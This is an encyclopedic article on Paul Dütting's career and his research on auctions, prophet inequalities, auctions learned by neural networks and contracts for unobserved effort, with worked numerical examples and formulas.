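# Paul Dütting: career and research in algorithmic game theory

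## Career and early work on auctions

Paul Dütting (also spelled Duetting in his papers) is a computer scientist at Google Research in Zurich. He works in algorithmic game theory, a field between computer science and economics that studies procedures whose inputs come from people or firms with their own interests. In an auction, the usual example, the seller chooses a winner and a price based on the bids, and the bidders choose those bids for their own benefit. Since 2009 he and his co-authors have published on auctions, posted prices, contracts for work that the employer cannot observe and, from 2023, text that several language models write together.

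### Posts, honours and co-authors

Dütting, a German citizen born in Cameroon in 1983, completed a master's degree in computer science in Karlsruhe in 2008 and then did his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne. Monika Henzinger directed his thesis, *Challenges in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2013), and Boi Faltings co-directed it. The CV at the end of the thesis lists summers at Harvard with David Parkes in 2010 and at Google Zurich with Radu Jurca in 2011.

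He then worked with Éva Tardos at Cornell and Tim Roughgarden at Stanford, with a Swiss National Science Foundation fellowship that ran from May 2013 to April 2014. He was an LSE Fellow in mathematics at the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2014–15 and a senior researcher at ETH Zurich in 2015–16. From 2016 to 2020 he was on the LSE faculty, where he was an associate professor. He became a visitor at Google in 2019 and joined its staff in 2020. LSE's profile, *Dr Paul Dütting*, lists his posts at the three institutions without dates. The dates come from *Paul Duetting*, a listing on the aggregator Coursalytics, which is the only source for the LSE and Google dates, so those are best treated as approximate. He remains a Visiting Senior Fellow at LSE, and his homepage, of which NetAtlas keeps a copy, gives his Google title as Staff Research Scientist.

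Dütting won the best poster award at the World Wide Web conference in 2010, with Henzinger and Ingmar Weber, for work on the value of personal recommendations. He won the same conference's best paper award in 2024 for *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. His paper on learning payment rules from data shared the 2012 best paper award at EC, the ACM conference on economics and computation, according to SIGecom's *EC Best Paper Awards*. He has also held a Marie Curie fellowship.

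Dütting had three papers on the EC programme in 2019. One of them, *Prophet Inequalities for i.i.d. Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution*, written with José Correa, Felix Fischer and Kevin Schewior, won the Best Full Paper award, according to SIGecom's *Conference Overview* (2019). The other two were a paper on inaccurate priors with Thomas Kesselheim and one on simple contracts with Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen. A separate Best Paper award went to Peter Troyan and Marek Pycia.

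Except for his thesis, which draws on three joint papers, every publication listed under *Paul Dütting* in the dblp bibliography has co-authors. He works with different groups of co-authors on different subjects.

| Subject | Frequent co-authors | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching bidders to items, advertising auctions | Monika Henzinger, Ingmar Weber, Martin Starnberger | 2009–2018 |
| Auctions for ranked slots | Felix Fischer, David Parkes | 2011–2024 |
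| Auctions designed by machine learning | David Parkes, Zhe Feng, Harikrishna Narasimhan | 2012–2024 |
| Posted prices and prophet inequalities | Thomas Kesselheim, Brendan Lucier, José Correa, Felix Fischer | 2016–2024 |
| Contracts | Inbal Talgam-Cohen, Michal Feldman, Tomer Ezra, Tim Roughgarden | 2018–2025 |
| Choosing good subsets of changing data | Federico Fusco, Silvio Lattanzi, Ashkan Norouzi-Fard | 2022–2025 |
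| Auctions and persuasion with language models | Renato Paes Leme, Haifeng Xu, Song Zuo | 2023–2025 |

### A second-price auction with three bids

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports or bids into an outcome and payments. Mechanism design is the study of which rules give good outcomes when participants act in their own interest. In the work below, a good outcome is usually *efficient*, meaning the goods are allocated so that their total value to participants is as high as possible.

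Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla want the same painting, which is worth 10 francs to Anna, 7 to Ben and 4 to Carla, but the seller does not know these values. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, Anna wins, pays 7 francs and comes out 3 ahead. This auction goes back to William Vickrey's 1961 work, and Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019) count it among the theory's success stories in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*.

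No bidder can do better by lying about what the painting is worth to them. Anna pays 7 whether she bids 8, 10 or 100, and if she bids below 7, she loses the painting and her gain of 3 francs. Ben can win only by bidding above 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Carla would lose even more by winning. The same reasoning holds whatever the others bid, so each bidder can bid truthfully without guessing what the others will do. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so if Anna bid her true value of 10, she would gain nothing. She would want to bid just over 7, but to do that she would need to know Ben's bid.

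The figure of 7 is Anna's critical bid: the lowest bid at which a participant would still get the better outcome. Critical bids make sense only if the rule is monotone, which means that a higher bid never gives the bidder a worse outcome. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 how tightly the two ideas fit together. Let $x(v)$ be the amount a bidder with value $v$ can expect to win. In equilibrium $x$ must not fall as $v$ rises, and if a bidder with value zero pays nothing, the expected payment has to be

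$$p(v) = v\,x(v) - \int_0^v x(z)\,dz.$$

For a single painting, $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the critical bid $c$, so the formula gives a price of $v - (v - c) = c$. The seller's decision about who should win therefore determines the price.

### Selling ranked slots

Search engines sell several advertising slots at once, and an advertisement at the top of the results page brings in more customers than one further down. A position auction assigns such ranked slots to bidders, giving each bidder at most one. In the standard model, bidder $i$ values slot $j$ at $\beta_j v_i$, where $v_i$ is the bidder's value for a customer and $\beta_j$ is the relative worth of the slot, which is the same for all bidders.

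Anna, Ben and Carla again value each customer at 10, 7 and 4, respectively. The top slot brings one customer and the second brings 0.6, so the efficient assignment gives Anna the top slot and Ben the second. Three payment rules could determine what they pay.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) extends the second-price idea by charging each winner the loss she causes the others. Without Anna, Ben would move up and gain 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, and Carla would take the second slot and gain 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so Anna pays 5.2. Ben displaces only Carla, so he pays 2.4. The seller earns 7.6, and truthful bidding is again optimal for everyone.

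The generalized second-price auction (GSP) charges each winner the next bid below their own. It is a natural extension of the painting auction, but it isn't truthful. If everyone bids truthfully, Anna pays 7 for the top slot and gains 3. By bidding less than Ben, she could get the second slot for 2.4 and gain 3.6. The generalized first-price auction (GFP), which charges winners their own bids, isn't truthful either. Yet all the major search engines used GSP when Dütting finished his thesis, and in much of his early work with Fischer and Parkes he tried to explain how that could be reasonable.

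### One number or many

In practice, bidders for slots submit one number rather than a separate price for each, and the auctioneer scales that number down for the lower slots. In *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011) studied how this restriction affects an auction's equilibria, which are sets of bids where no bidder can gain by changing only their own bid.

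They started from a problem that the economist Paul Milgrom had pointed out. With separate bids for each slot, Anna can bid 10 for the top slot and nothing for the second, Ben can bid 4.2 for the second and nothing for the top, and Carla can stay out. Under GSP both winners then pay zero. Nobody gains by deviating, because Ben would pay 10 for a slot worth 7 to him, and Carla would pay 4.2 for one worth 2.4 to her. VCG has the same equilibrium, and if submitting a bid costs even a little, no other equilibrium remains. If each bidder must instead submit a single bid that applies to both slots, Ben can't bid for the second slot without also bidding for the top one, so Anna has to pay for hers.

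The restriction might create bad equilibria of its own. A simplification that creates none is *tight*. Under Milgrom's test for tightness, whenever the other bidders use restricted bids, each bidder must have a restricted bid that does at least as well as any unrestricted one. Any equilibrium under the restriction then remains an equilibrium when the restriction is lifted. Single-number GSP and VCG both pass this test. If the auctioneer scales bids by the true relative values, both also keep the VCG outcome as an equilibrium and, with at least two bidders and two slots, never earn zero.

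Revenue above zero can still be very low, however. Dütting and colleagues constructed cases with three bidders in which the VCG outcome raises arbitrarily high revenue while another equilibrium of the single-number auction raises almost nothing. The auctioneer may also have the scale wrong, because some people click out of curiosity and never buy, and the search engine can observe clicks but not purchases, which only the advertiser sees.

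For GSP they found a surprisingly simple remedy, which is to stop scaling and treat the one number as the same offer for every slot. In the example, bids of 10, 5.2 and 2.4 form an equilibrium in which Anna pays 5.2 and Ben 2.4. These are exactly the VCG prices, and the auctioneer never needed to know the figure 0.6. The main theorem then puts a floor under revenue. It assumes that bidders know one another's values, that they agree on strictly declining relative slot values, and that the equilibrium is efficient. Unscaled GSP then earns at least

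$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R - P_1),$$

where $R$ is the VCG revenue and $P_1$ the VCG price of the top slot. No such floor exists for VCG. Any restriction of VCG that keeps the VCG outcome available, whatever the true slot values, also has an efficient equilibrium with revenue as close to zero as one likes.

Dütting calls this analysis a strong argument for the auction that search engines use, but that seems generous. The floor in the example is only ½ × (7.6 − 5.2) = 1.2 francs out of 7.6, and it vanishes when the top slot brings in nearly all the money. The floor also applies to unscaled bids, while the single-number auctions used in practice scale them.

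The same paper studies combinatorial auctions, where bidders want bundles of items and the number of possible bundles doubles with each new item. Here, bidders may bid only on bundles from a given list. For bidders who know nothing about one another, VCG with such a list is tight exactly when the list contains the complement of every bundle on it and the union of every two listed bundles that have no items in common. Bidding truthfully on the listed bundles is then optimal, but the restriction can greatly reduce the number of bidders who get what they want. For example, if $k$ bidders each want a different one of $k$ items and the list has only $2^m$ bundles, at most $m$ of the bidders can get their item, while a full auction would satisfy all $k$.

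### When bidders know less about each other

The results on search advertising assume that bidders know one another's values. Advertisers who bid constantly and see statistics on rival bids may come close to knowing them, but newcomers don't. In *Expressiveness and Robustness of First-Price Position Auctions*, Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2013) therefore sought a single auction that has an efficient equilibrium whether bidders know the others' values or only the distribution behind them. They also wanted every efficient equilibrium to raise at least the VCG revenue.

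Three payment rules, each with either separate bids or a single number, give six candidates, and earlier results eliminate all but GFP with separate bids. VCG and GSP with separate bids have the zero-revenue equilibrium, and with single numbers their revenue can still fall arbitrarily far below the VCG level. Single-number GFP works when bidders know only the distribution of values, but it may have no equilibrium when they know the values themselves.

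That leaves GFP with separate bids. When bidders know the values, it has an equilibrium with the VCG payments, all its equilibria are efficient, and none raises less revenue than VCG. In the equilibrium with VCG payments, each bidder bids their value for each slot minus what they would gain under VCG (4.8 for Anna, 1.8 for Ben, nothing for Carla). Anna therefore bids 5.2 and 1.2, Ben 5.2 and 2.4, and Carla 4 and 2.4. If ties go to the efficient assignment, the prices are again 5.2 and 2.4. The strategy behind the zero-revenue equilibrium no longer works, because a bidder who defends her slot with a bid of 10 has to pay 10.

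The main theorem concerns bidders who know only the distribution. It assumes that each bidder's values come from one number $v_i$ and the common slot values $\beta_j$, that the bidders know the $\beta_j$, and that the $v_i$ are independent draws from the same continuous distribution with bounded support. GFP with separate bids then has an efficient equilibrium with the same expected payments as truthful VCG. In it, a bidder offers for slot $j$ what she would expect to pay under VCG if she won that slot:

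$$b_j(v) = \sum_{s=j}^{k} (\beta_s - \beta_{s+1})\; \mathbb{E}\big[v_{(s+1)} \,\big|\, v \text{ is the } j\text{-th highest value}\big].$$

Here $v_{(s+1)}$ is the value ranked $s+1$, and $\beta_{k+1}$ is zero. With three bidders, values distributed uniformly from zero upwards, and the slots of the example, the formula gives about $0.47v$ for the top slot and $0.3v$ for the second. A bidder can calculate these amounts from her own value and the distribution, which are all she knows. The revenue part of the theorem is easy to prove because Myerson's formula fixes the expected payments in any efficient equilibrium. Existence is harder to prove because the bid now has more dimensions than the value behind it, and the standard technique fails. The proof starts at the bottom slot and works upwards, showing at each step that the proposed bid is optimal given the proposed bids on the slots below.

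In 2011 fewer bids helped, while in 2013 the auction that did best needed more bids than the bidders had values. The payment rule probably accounts for most of the difference. Under VCG and GSP, bidders can sometimes bid high without paying anything, so they can misuse the extra freedom, while under GFP they pay the full amount of every winning bid. Dütting and colleagues conclude that the extra expressiveness is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness, though "necessary" applies only among these six auctions.

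Search engines kept auctions in which each advertiser bids a single number. GoTo, later renamed Overture, sold the first successful search advertising and charged winners their own bids (the generalized first-price auction, or GFP). Google and Microsoft charge the next bid down (the generalized second-price auction, or GSP). Facebook uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, but to place advertisements in a news feed, which is a different problem. In *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification*, Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2016) assumed single-number bids and asked how wrong the auctioneer's estimates of the slot values can be before there is no efficient equilibrium. GSP tolerates a strictly larger set of errors than VCG when bidders know one another's values, and GFP tolerates a strictly larger set than VCG when they know only the distribution. VCG can lack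 an efficient equilibrium even when the estimates are very nearly right.

The problem in their examples arises when the auctioneer underestimates the lower slots. Those slots become too cheap, bidders with high values lower their bids to get them, and the order of the bids stops matching the order of the values. This affects VCG sooner because its payments are lower for the same bids and because one bid can affect the payments of many other bidders. When the estimates are correct, the advantage returns to VCG, which is truthful whatever bidders know. Neither rival beats VCG in every setting. GSP may have no efficient equilibrium when bidders know only the distribution of values, and single-number GFP may have none when they know the values themselves.

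## Posted prices and auctions designed by machine learning, from 2012

In 2012 Dütting and Parkes began to use machine learning to find payment rules for auctions where no convenient formula exists. Since 2013, when he wrote his first paper on the subject with Robert Kleinberg, Dütting has also worked on sales in which the seller can't wait for every bid and must answer each buyer before the next arrives, as when a theatre sells seats by telephone. In both lines of work, the seller knows something about buyers in general but not what the current buyers want.

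### One item, one price

Suppose a seller has one item. She gets a sure offer of 1 and then, with probability 1/100, an offer of 100. She must answer the first before she learns whether the second will come. If she knew in advance, she would take the 100 when it comes and the 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. Without that knowledge, she averages 1 whether she accepts the first offer or waits, so no rule gives her a higher average. If the second offer is 1,000 with probability 1/1,000, she would average 1.999 with advance knowledge and still only 1 without it. No rule can therefore guarantee her more than about half of what she would average if she knew the offers in advance.

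A prophet inequality guarantees a seller who must accept or reject offers one at a time some fraction of the expected value that a seller who sees all the offers in advance would get. In the 1970s, Ulrich Krengel, Louis Sucheston and D. J. H. Garling proved that the seller can always get at least half if the offers are independent and their distributions are known. Ester Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that the seller can achieve this with a single threshold fixed in advance.

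One threshold that works is half the expected highest value. Call the expected highest value $M$, post a price of $M/2$, and let $q$ be the probability that the item sells. The expected revenue is $q \cdot M/2$. The buyers' gains make up the rest of the total value. Each buyer finds the item unsold with probability at least $1-q$, and her own value has no influence on whether it is. The buyers together therefore gain at least $1-q$ times the expected amount by which the highest value exceeds the price, which is at least $M - M/2$. Adding the two parts gives

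$$q\cdot\frac{M}{2} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{M}{2} = \frac{M}{2}.$$

In the example the price is 0.995, so the seller accepts the sure offer. A posted price is also truthful, since buyers report nothing and buy if the item is worth more to them than the price.

### Balanced prices

When a seller posts prices for many items, each price has to be high enough that a buyer with a low value doesn't take an item someone else values more, and low enough that the other buyer still wants it when she arrives. In *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (2016), Dütting, Michal Feldman, Thomas Kesselheim and Brendan Lucier turned this into two conditions that a seller can check as if she knew every buyer's values.

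Let $\text{OPT}$ be the highest total value that the items can bring, and let $R(x)$ be the highest total value still available after buyers have taken the items $x$. Prices are $(\alpha,\beta)$-balanced if, for every $x$ and every $x'$ that the seller could still sell afterwards,

$$\text{price}(x) \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(\text{OPT} - R(x)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{price}(x') \le \beta\, R(x).$$

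Prices are balanced if the prices of the items sold cover a share of the value lost by selling them, and the unsold items do not cost much more than the value they can still bring. For a single item, the highest value is a balanced price with $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

The real seller knows only the distributions of the buyers' values. She computes balanced prices for each possible set of values, averages them, and multiplies the average by $\alpha/(1+\alpha\beta)$. By the main theorem, these prices secure at least $1/(1+\alpha\beta)$ of the expected optimum. For a single item, the price is half the expected highest value, the threshold derived above.

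The step from known to random values rests on a thought experiment. An arriving buyer knows her own values but not those of the others, so she imagines a crowd with values drawn from the same distributions and considers the bundle she would get if someone divided the unsold items optimally between her and that crowd. She may prefer a different purchase, but she can't end up worse off than with this one. Because values are independent, and earlier sales don't depend on hers, she and the imagined crowd look on average just like a fresh set of buyers. The two conditions hold for every such set, so they also hold on average. Write $R$ for the expected value a fresh set of buyers could get from the leftovers, $\text{OPT}$ now for the expected optimum, and $\delta$ for the factor that scales the prices. Then

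$$\text{buyers' gains} \ge (1-\delta\beta)\,R, \qquad \text{revenue} \ge \tfrac{\delta}{\alpha}\,(\text{OPT} - R).$$

With $\delta = \alpha/(1+\alpha\beta)$, both coefficients equal $1/(1+\alpha\beta)$, and $R$ drops out of the sum.

This makes new cases fairly easy. One example is buyers with *XOS* values, where each buyer has several lists of item values and a bundle is worth its highest total on any one list. This class includes all values with diminishing returns. Pricing each item at its entry on the list that determines its buyer's value in the optimal allocation gives $\alpha = \beta = 1$, so the seller still secures half, as she does with one item. The best previous efficient method secured about 0.32.

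Prices do much worse when items are worth more together. Suppose the first buyer wants any one of $d$ items and values it at 1, while the second values the full set at $d$ and anything less at nothing. If every price is above 1, nobody buys. If any price is below 1, the first buyer takes an item and the second buys nothing. Either way, the sale yields a value of at most 1, when $d$ was possible. For bundles of up to $d$ items, balanced prices guarantee about $1/(4d-2)$ of the best possible value, which is within a constant factor of the most that prices can guarantee. *Generalized Prophet Inequalities for Online Auctions* (2026) credits the framework with a unifying perspective on many earlier results. The framework also makes the proofs much shorter.

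### When a bundle is worth no more than its parts

Values are *subadditive* if a bundle is never worth more than its parts are worth separately: $v(S \cup T) \le v(S) + v(T)$. This class is wider than XOS. Suppose there are three rings, and any one is worth 1, any two together are worth 1, and all three together are worth 2. These values are subadditive but not XOS, because any list that gives the three rings a total of 2 gives some pair more than 1.

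Approximating subadditive values by XOS values can lose a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, $m$. Balanced prices can't avoid this loss. They add up to roughly the value of the optimal allocation, so buyers can afford most of the items, even though it may be better to sell only a few that carry most of the value. Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier used higher prices to reduce the loss to the order of $\log\log m$ in *An O(log log m) Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (2020).

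They derived their prices from a game over the bundle $U$ that a buyer would get in the optimal allocation. The buyer picks a random set of items to go for. An opponent, who stands for earlier customers, picks a random set to remove, but may not remove any item with a higher probability than the buyer asks for it. If the buyer asks for each item with probability $q$, any given item is in both sets with probability at most $q^2$. Let $f(q)$ be the highest expected value of a random set that includes no item with probability above $q$. Subadditivity then leaves the buyer at least

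$$f(q) - f(q^2).$$

The proof uses $q = 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256$ and so on, each the square of the one before. Adding up the guarantees for these values cancels everything except $f(1/2)$, which is at least half the value of $U$, and a negligible last term. The number of squarings needed grows like $\log\log m$. For 65,536 items, five values of $q$ suffice, so at least one of them secures about a tenth of the bundle's value. Linear-programming duality converts the game into prices, and a seller can compute suitable prices efficiently if she can ask what a buyer would purchase at given prices. Dütting and his co-authors showed by example that the method can't do better as long as the buyer asks for every item with the same probability. They conjectured that unequal probabilities would give a constant-factor guarantee.

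Correa and Cristi (2023), in *A Constant Factor Prophet Inequality for Online Combinatorial Auctions*, used a different method to guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum, one sixth, however many items there are. Their rule sets a random threshold score for each item before the sale. Each arriving buyer then gets random scores that depend on her values, and she receives the remaining items on which her score beats the threshold. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist but gives no efficient way to find them. MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations*, gave a rule that runs in polynomial time on average and guarantees a fraction arbitrarily close to one sixth.

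Cristi and Zhang (2026) report in *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions* that Kroll and co-authors have since raised the guarantee to a quarter. Cristi and Zhang also proved that no rule can guarantee half in general. Some rule still guarantees half with three buyers, but they built a case with four where every rule falls short, and with more buyers no rule can guarantee more than about 0.444. Subadditive buyers are therefore harder than XOS buyers, though only by a constant factor. The 2020 paper still matters because it uses fixed item prices, the simplest form of sale. MacRury and colleagues list as an open question whether such prices can guarantee a constant share.

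### Prices from data

All these guarantees assume that the seller knows the distributions, but she may have only past data. In *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution*, the work that later won the EC award, Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) studied $n$ offers drawn from one unknown distribution. When the distribution is known, the best possible guarantee for such offers is about 0.745.

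Without any data, the seller can reject the first 37% of offers and then take the first one that beats them all. This rule solves the classic secretary problem of picking the single best candidate from a random sequence, and here it guarantees a factor of $1/e \approx 0.368$. No rule can guarantee more, even though the seller can learn from early offers and a good second-best offer also counts. Correa and colleagues showed that for any rule there is a distribution whose possible values lie so far apart that only the highest one matters, and on which the rule can respond only to whether an offer is the best so far. Samples don't improve the guarantee either if their number grows more slowly than the number of offers, $n$.

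With $n-1$ samples, the seller can take their maximum as the threshold for the first offer. If she rejects the offer, she adds it to the samples, throws out one at random, and uses the new maximum for the next offer. At each step the pool behaves like $n-1$ fresh samples, so she accepts with probability $1/n$, and what she accepts is worth as much on average as the best of $n$ offers. The guarantee is therefore the probability that she accepts anything at all:

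$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^n \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.632.$$

Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2020) raised this to 0.648 in *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets* by varying the size of the subset used to set the threshold. The method in the 2018 paper needed on the order of $n^2$ samples to approach 0.745. Rubinstein, Wang and Weinberg (2019) reduced this to a multiple of $n$ in *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples*.

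| Samples from the common distribution | Best guarantee in these papers | Upper limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| None, or far fewer than $n$ | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| $n$ | 0.648 | 0.693 |
| A large enough multiple of $n$ | Just under 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Distribution known | 0.745 | 0.745 |

Rubinstein and colleagues also showed that if each offer has its own distribution, one sample from each is enough for the optimal half. A simple argument shows that setting the price at the highest sample secures at least a quarter. With probability at least 1/4, the largest number among all samples and real values is a real value and the second largest is a sample. In that case, the item goes to the buyer with the highest value.

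This is harder with several items, because "highest" and "next highest" no longer have an obvious meaning for bundles. In *Online Combinatorial Allocations and Auctions with Few Samples*, Dütting, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) showed how balanced prices can fail. Suppose one buyer values a single random item at 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing to anyone. If she wanted the third item in the sample, the seller prices it at 1/2 and the rest near zero, so if she wants the seventh in the actual sale, an earlier buyer has probably already bought it for almost nothing.

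For XOS buyers they found two ways around the problem. The first algorithm secures a constant share with one sample per buyer. It simulates a sale in which later buyers can take items from earlier ones by compensating them, and gives a real buyer only those items that she would probably have kept. The algorithm isn't truthful, because a buyer chooses a bundle as if everything were available and may get only part of it. The second method is truthful and comes arbitrarily close to half, but the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It posts prices at which each item sells with probability exactly one half. These "median" prices avoid the need to estimate an average, which can depend heavily on an enormous value too rare to appear reliably in any fixed number of samples.

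The 2024 results don't cover all subadditive buyers. Chawla and Dang (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations*, extended the single-sample result to them with a guarantee of 1/120, using a score generator that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra proposed. They didn't try to optimise the constant, and 1/120 is too small to recommend the rule to a seller. The result is interesting because the guarantee doesn't shrink as the sale grows.

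*Trading Prophets* (2023), which Dütting wrote with Correa, Cristi and others, studies a trader who can buy as well as sell. When independent prices arrive in an arbitrary order, no strategy can guarantee the trader a constant share of the expected profit available to someone who knows all the prices in advance. Such a guarantee is possible when the prices arrive in random order.

### Payment rules from a classifier

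Myerson's formula gives the payments for a monotone allocation rule when each bidder's value is a single number, but it doesn't apply when bidders want bundles. VCG payments require computing the optimal allocation, which may take too long. In *Payment Rules through Discriminant-Based Classifiers* (2012), Dütting, Fischer, Parkes and three co-authors proposed learning the payments from examples.

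They start with an allocation rule, such as a fast greedy algorithm, and a distribution of values. Running the rule on random draws produces examples of what a bidder gets, given her own values and everyone else's bids. They then train a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to predict the bundle. The classifier gives each possible bundle a score and predicts the one with the highest score, and they restrict the score to the form

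$$\text{score}(\text{bundle}) = \text{bidder's value for the bundle} - t(\text{others' bids},\ \text{bundle}).$$

The term $t$ becomes the price. If the classifier always predicts correctly, the allocation rule gives the bidder the bundle she likes best at prices she can't influence, so she has no reason to lie. In the painting auction, a perfect classifier would score winning as the bidder's value minus the highest rival bid, so the winner would pay the second-highest bid.

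Real classifiers make mistakes, and each mistake may let a bidder gain by lying. The most she could gain is her *regret*. Dütting and his co-authors aimed to make expected regret small instead of requiring truthfulness. They tested this on bundle auctions with greedy allocation and on a fair-assignment problem, and regret was low in both. Someone has to supply the allocation rule, so the approach can't find the auction that earns the most.

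### Learning the whole auction

Myerson also found the auction that maximizes revenue from selling one item. With several items and several bidders, exact solutions are known only for very restricted cases. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Zhe Feng, Harikrishna Narasimhan and Parkes used a neural network to search for revenue-maximizing auctions with several items. dblp lists four versions of the paper, from a 2017 preprint to a 2024 article in the *Journal of the ACM*. Sai Srivatsa Ravindranath joined them for the later versions.

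Their network, RegretNet, takes all bids as input and has two parts. One part outputs, for each item, the probability that each bidder gets it, and these probabilities never add up to more than one. The other outputs a fraction between zero and one for each bidder, who pays that fraction of what she bid for her expected allocation. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than her allocation is worth to her in expectation. Nothing in the design makes truthful bidding optimal, so training has to take care of that. Let $u_i(v_i; b)$ be the gain of bidder $i$ with true values $v_i$ when the bids are $b$. Her expected regret is

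$$\text{rgt}_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v_i'} u_i\big(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i})\big) - u_i\big(v_i; (v_i, v_{-i})\big)\Big],$$

where $v_{-i}$ are the values of the others. Training minimises

$$-\,\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \text{rgt}_i + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \text{rgt}_i^2.$$

Each round begins with a random batch of values. For every bidder, the algorithm searches for a profitable lie by starting from a false bid and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that increases her gain. It then adjusts the network to raise revenue and make any lies it found less profitable. Every so often, it increases the penalty $\lambda_i$ in proportion to the remaining regret.

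A useful test is a single buyer and two items. Her value for each item is uniform between 0 and 1, and the bundle is worth the sum. The known optimal auction offers either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.86, which earns 0.549 on average. RegretNet came very close without being given this solution, earning 0.554 with measured regret below 0.001. That is slightly more than any truthful auction can earn. The excess is small enough to be sampling noise, but it could also come from the remaining regret, because the revenue figure assumes that buyers tell the truth even when they would gain by lying.

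An auction with low measured regret may still reward lying. The search may miss a bidder's best lie, so measured regret is only a lower bound on true regret, and a few bidders may have much to gain even when the average is near zero. Wang and co-authors removed this problem in 2024 with GemNet, which learns menus of bundles and prices and then corrects them so that truthful bidding is exactly optimal. The revenue of such an auction is a valid lower bound on the optimal revenue, but it does not show how much more a better auction could earn.

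Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, supplied the missing upper bound on revenue. They attach a multiplier to each constraint that makes a lie unprofitable. If the multipliers balance like flows in a network, with as much entering each point as leaving it, they give a revenue figure that no truthful auction can exceed. Even a slight imbalance makes the figure useless, so they built a neural network that can produce only balanced multipliers and trained it to lower the bound. The bound is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7% for three bidders and two items.

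RegretNet's revenue can exceed these bounds, which settles a question the two-item test left open: RegretNet can overestimate the optimum because its auctions aren't quite truthful. The bounds are rigorous for values distributed uniformly over a range. For other distributions, Jiang and colleagues proved only that their figures approach a valid bound as the grid of possible values becomes finer.

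## Contracts for unobserved effort, from 2018

Bidders in an auction know what the goods are worth to them, but the seller doesn't. Someone who hires a salesperson or a web designer has a different problem, because she can't see how hard that person works. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen approached this problem as computer scientists in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), and Dütting has since worked on it with several groups of co-authors.

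### Paying for results

In the standard model, a principal offers a contract to an agent, who does the work. The agent chooses among actions with different costs, such as levels of effort, and each action leads to various results with known probabilities. The principal receives the reward from the result. She sees the result but not the action, so she can base payments only on the result. The payments can't be negative, a restriction known as limited liability. Both sides care only about their average gains.

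Suppose success is worth 10 francs to the principal and failure nothing. Effort costs the agent 2 francs and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. If she pays nothing, he makes no effort and she gets 2 on average. A linear contract pays him a fixed share $\alpha$ of the reward. He then makes the effort if

$$8\alpha - 2 \ge 2\alpha,$$

so his share must be at least one third. At exactly one third, the principal keeps about 5.33 and the agent gains 0.67 after his costs. Together they gain 6, and without limited liability she could have almost all of it by selling him the project for just under 6. He would then work hard because the whole reward would be his. Salespeople don't usually buy the company, however.

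When the only results are success and failure, no contract beats the best linear one. With more possible results, the principal can use linear programming to find, for each action, the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it. She then picks the action that leaves her the most. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with results worth 0, 1 or 7. Idling costs nothing and always produces 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal probability, while full effort costs 2 and produces 7 five times out of six and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for a 7 and nothing for a 1, which leaves the principal 3.5 on average. The best linear contract leaves her only 3. To get full effort with a linear contract, she must also pay for a 1, even though a 1 is more likely after moderate effort than after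 full effort.

### What a simple contract costs

An optimal contract can pay less for a better result. In one example in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the principal pays about 3.93 for a result worth 5, about 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for 5.2, because 5.2 occurs only when the agent takes a costlier action than the principal wants. A salesperson with such a contract would have reason to hide or cancel orders. A linear contract always pays more for a better result, so Dütting and colleagues asked how much a principal can lose by using one.

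If the agent has $n$ actions, the best linear contract earns at least $1/n$ of what the best contract earns. The proof follows the agent's choices as his share rises. Let $R_i$ be the expected reward from action $i$ and $c_i$ its cost, and number the actions in the order in which he takes them up. At the critical share $\alpha_i$, he is indifferent between actions $i-1$ and $i$, so $\alpha_i (R_i - R_{i-1}) = c_i - c_{i-1}$. The switch therefore raises the total gain of both sides by

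$$(R_i - R_{i-1}) - (c_i - c_{i-1}) = (1-\alpha_i)(R_i - R_{i-1}) \le (1-\alpha_i)R_i.$$

The right-hand side is what the principal earns at share $\alpha_i$. Adding up the steps shows that the highest possible total gain is at most the sum of $n$ amounts she could earn with linear contracts, so the largest of these amounts is at least $1/n$ of that gain.

In the worst case, she can lose this much. Suppose three actions bring rewards of 1, 100 and 10,000 and cost the agent 0, 98.01 and 9,997.02. She has to give up 99% of the reward to get the second action and 99.99% to get the third, so she keeps 1 whichever action she gets. If the reward reveals the action, she could instead pay 9,997.02 for a result of 10,000 and nothing otherwise, and keep 2.98.

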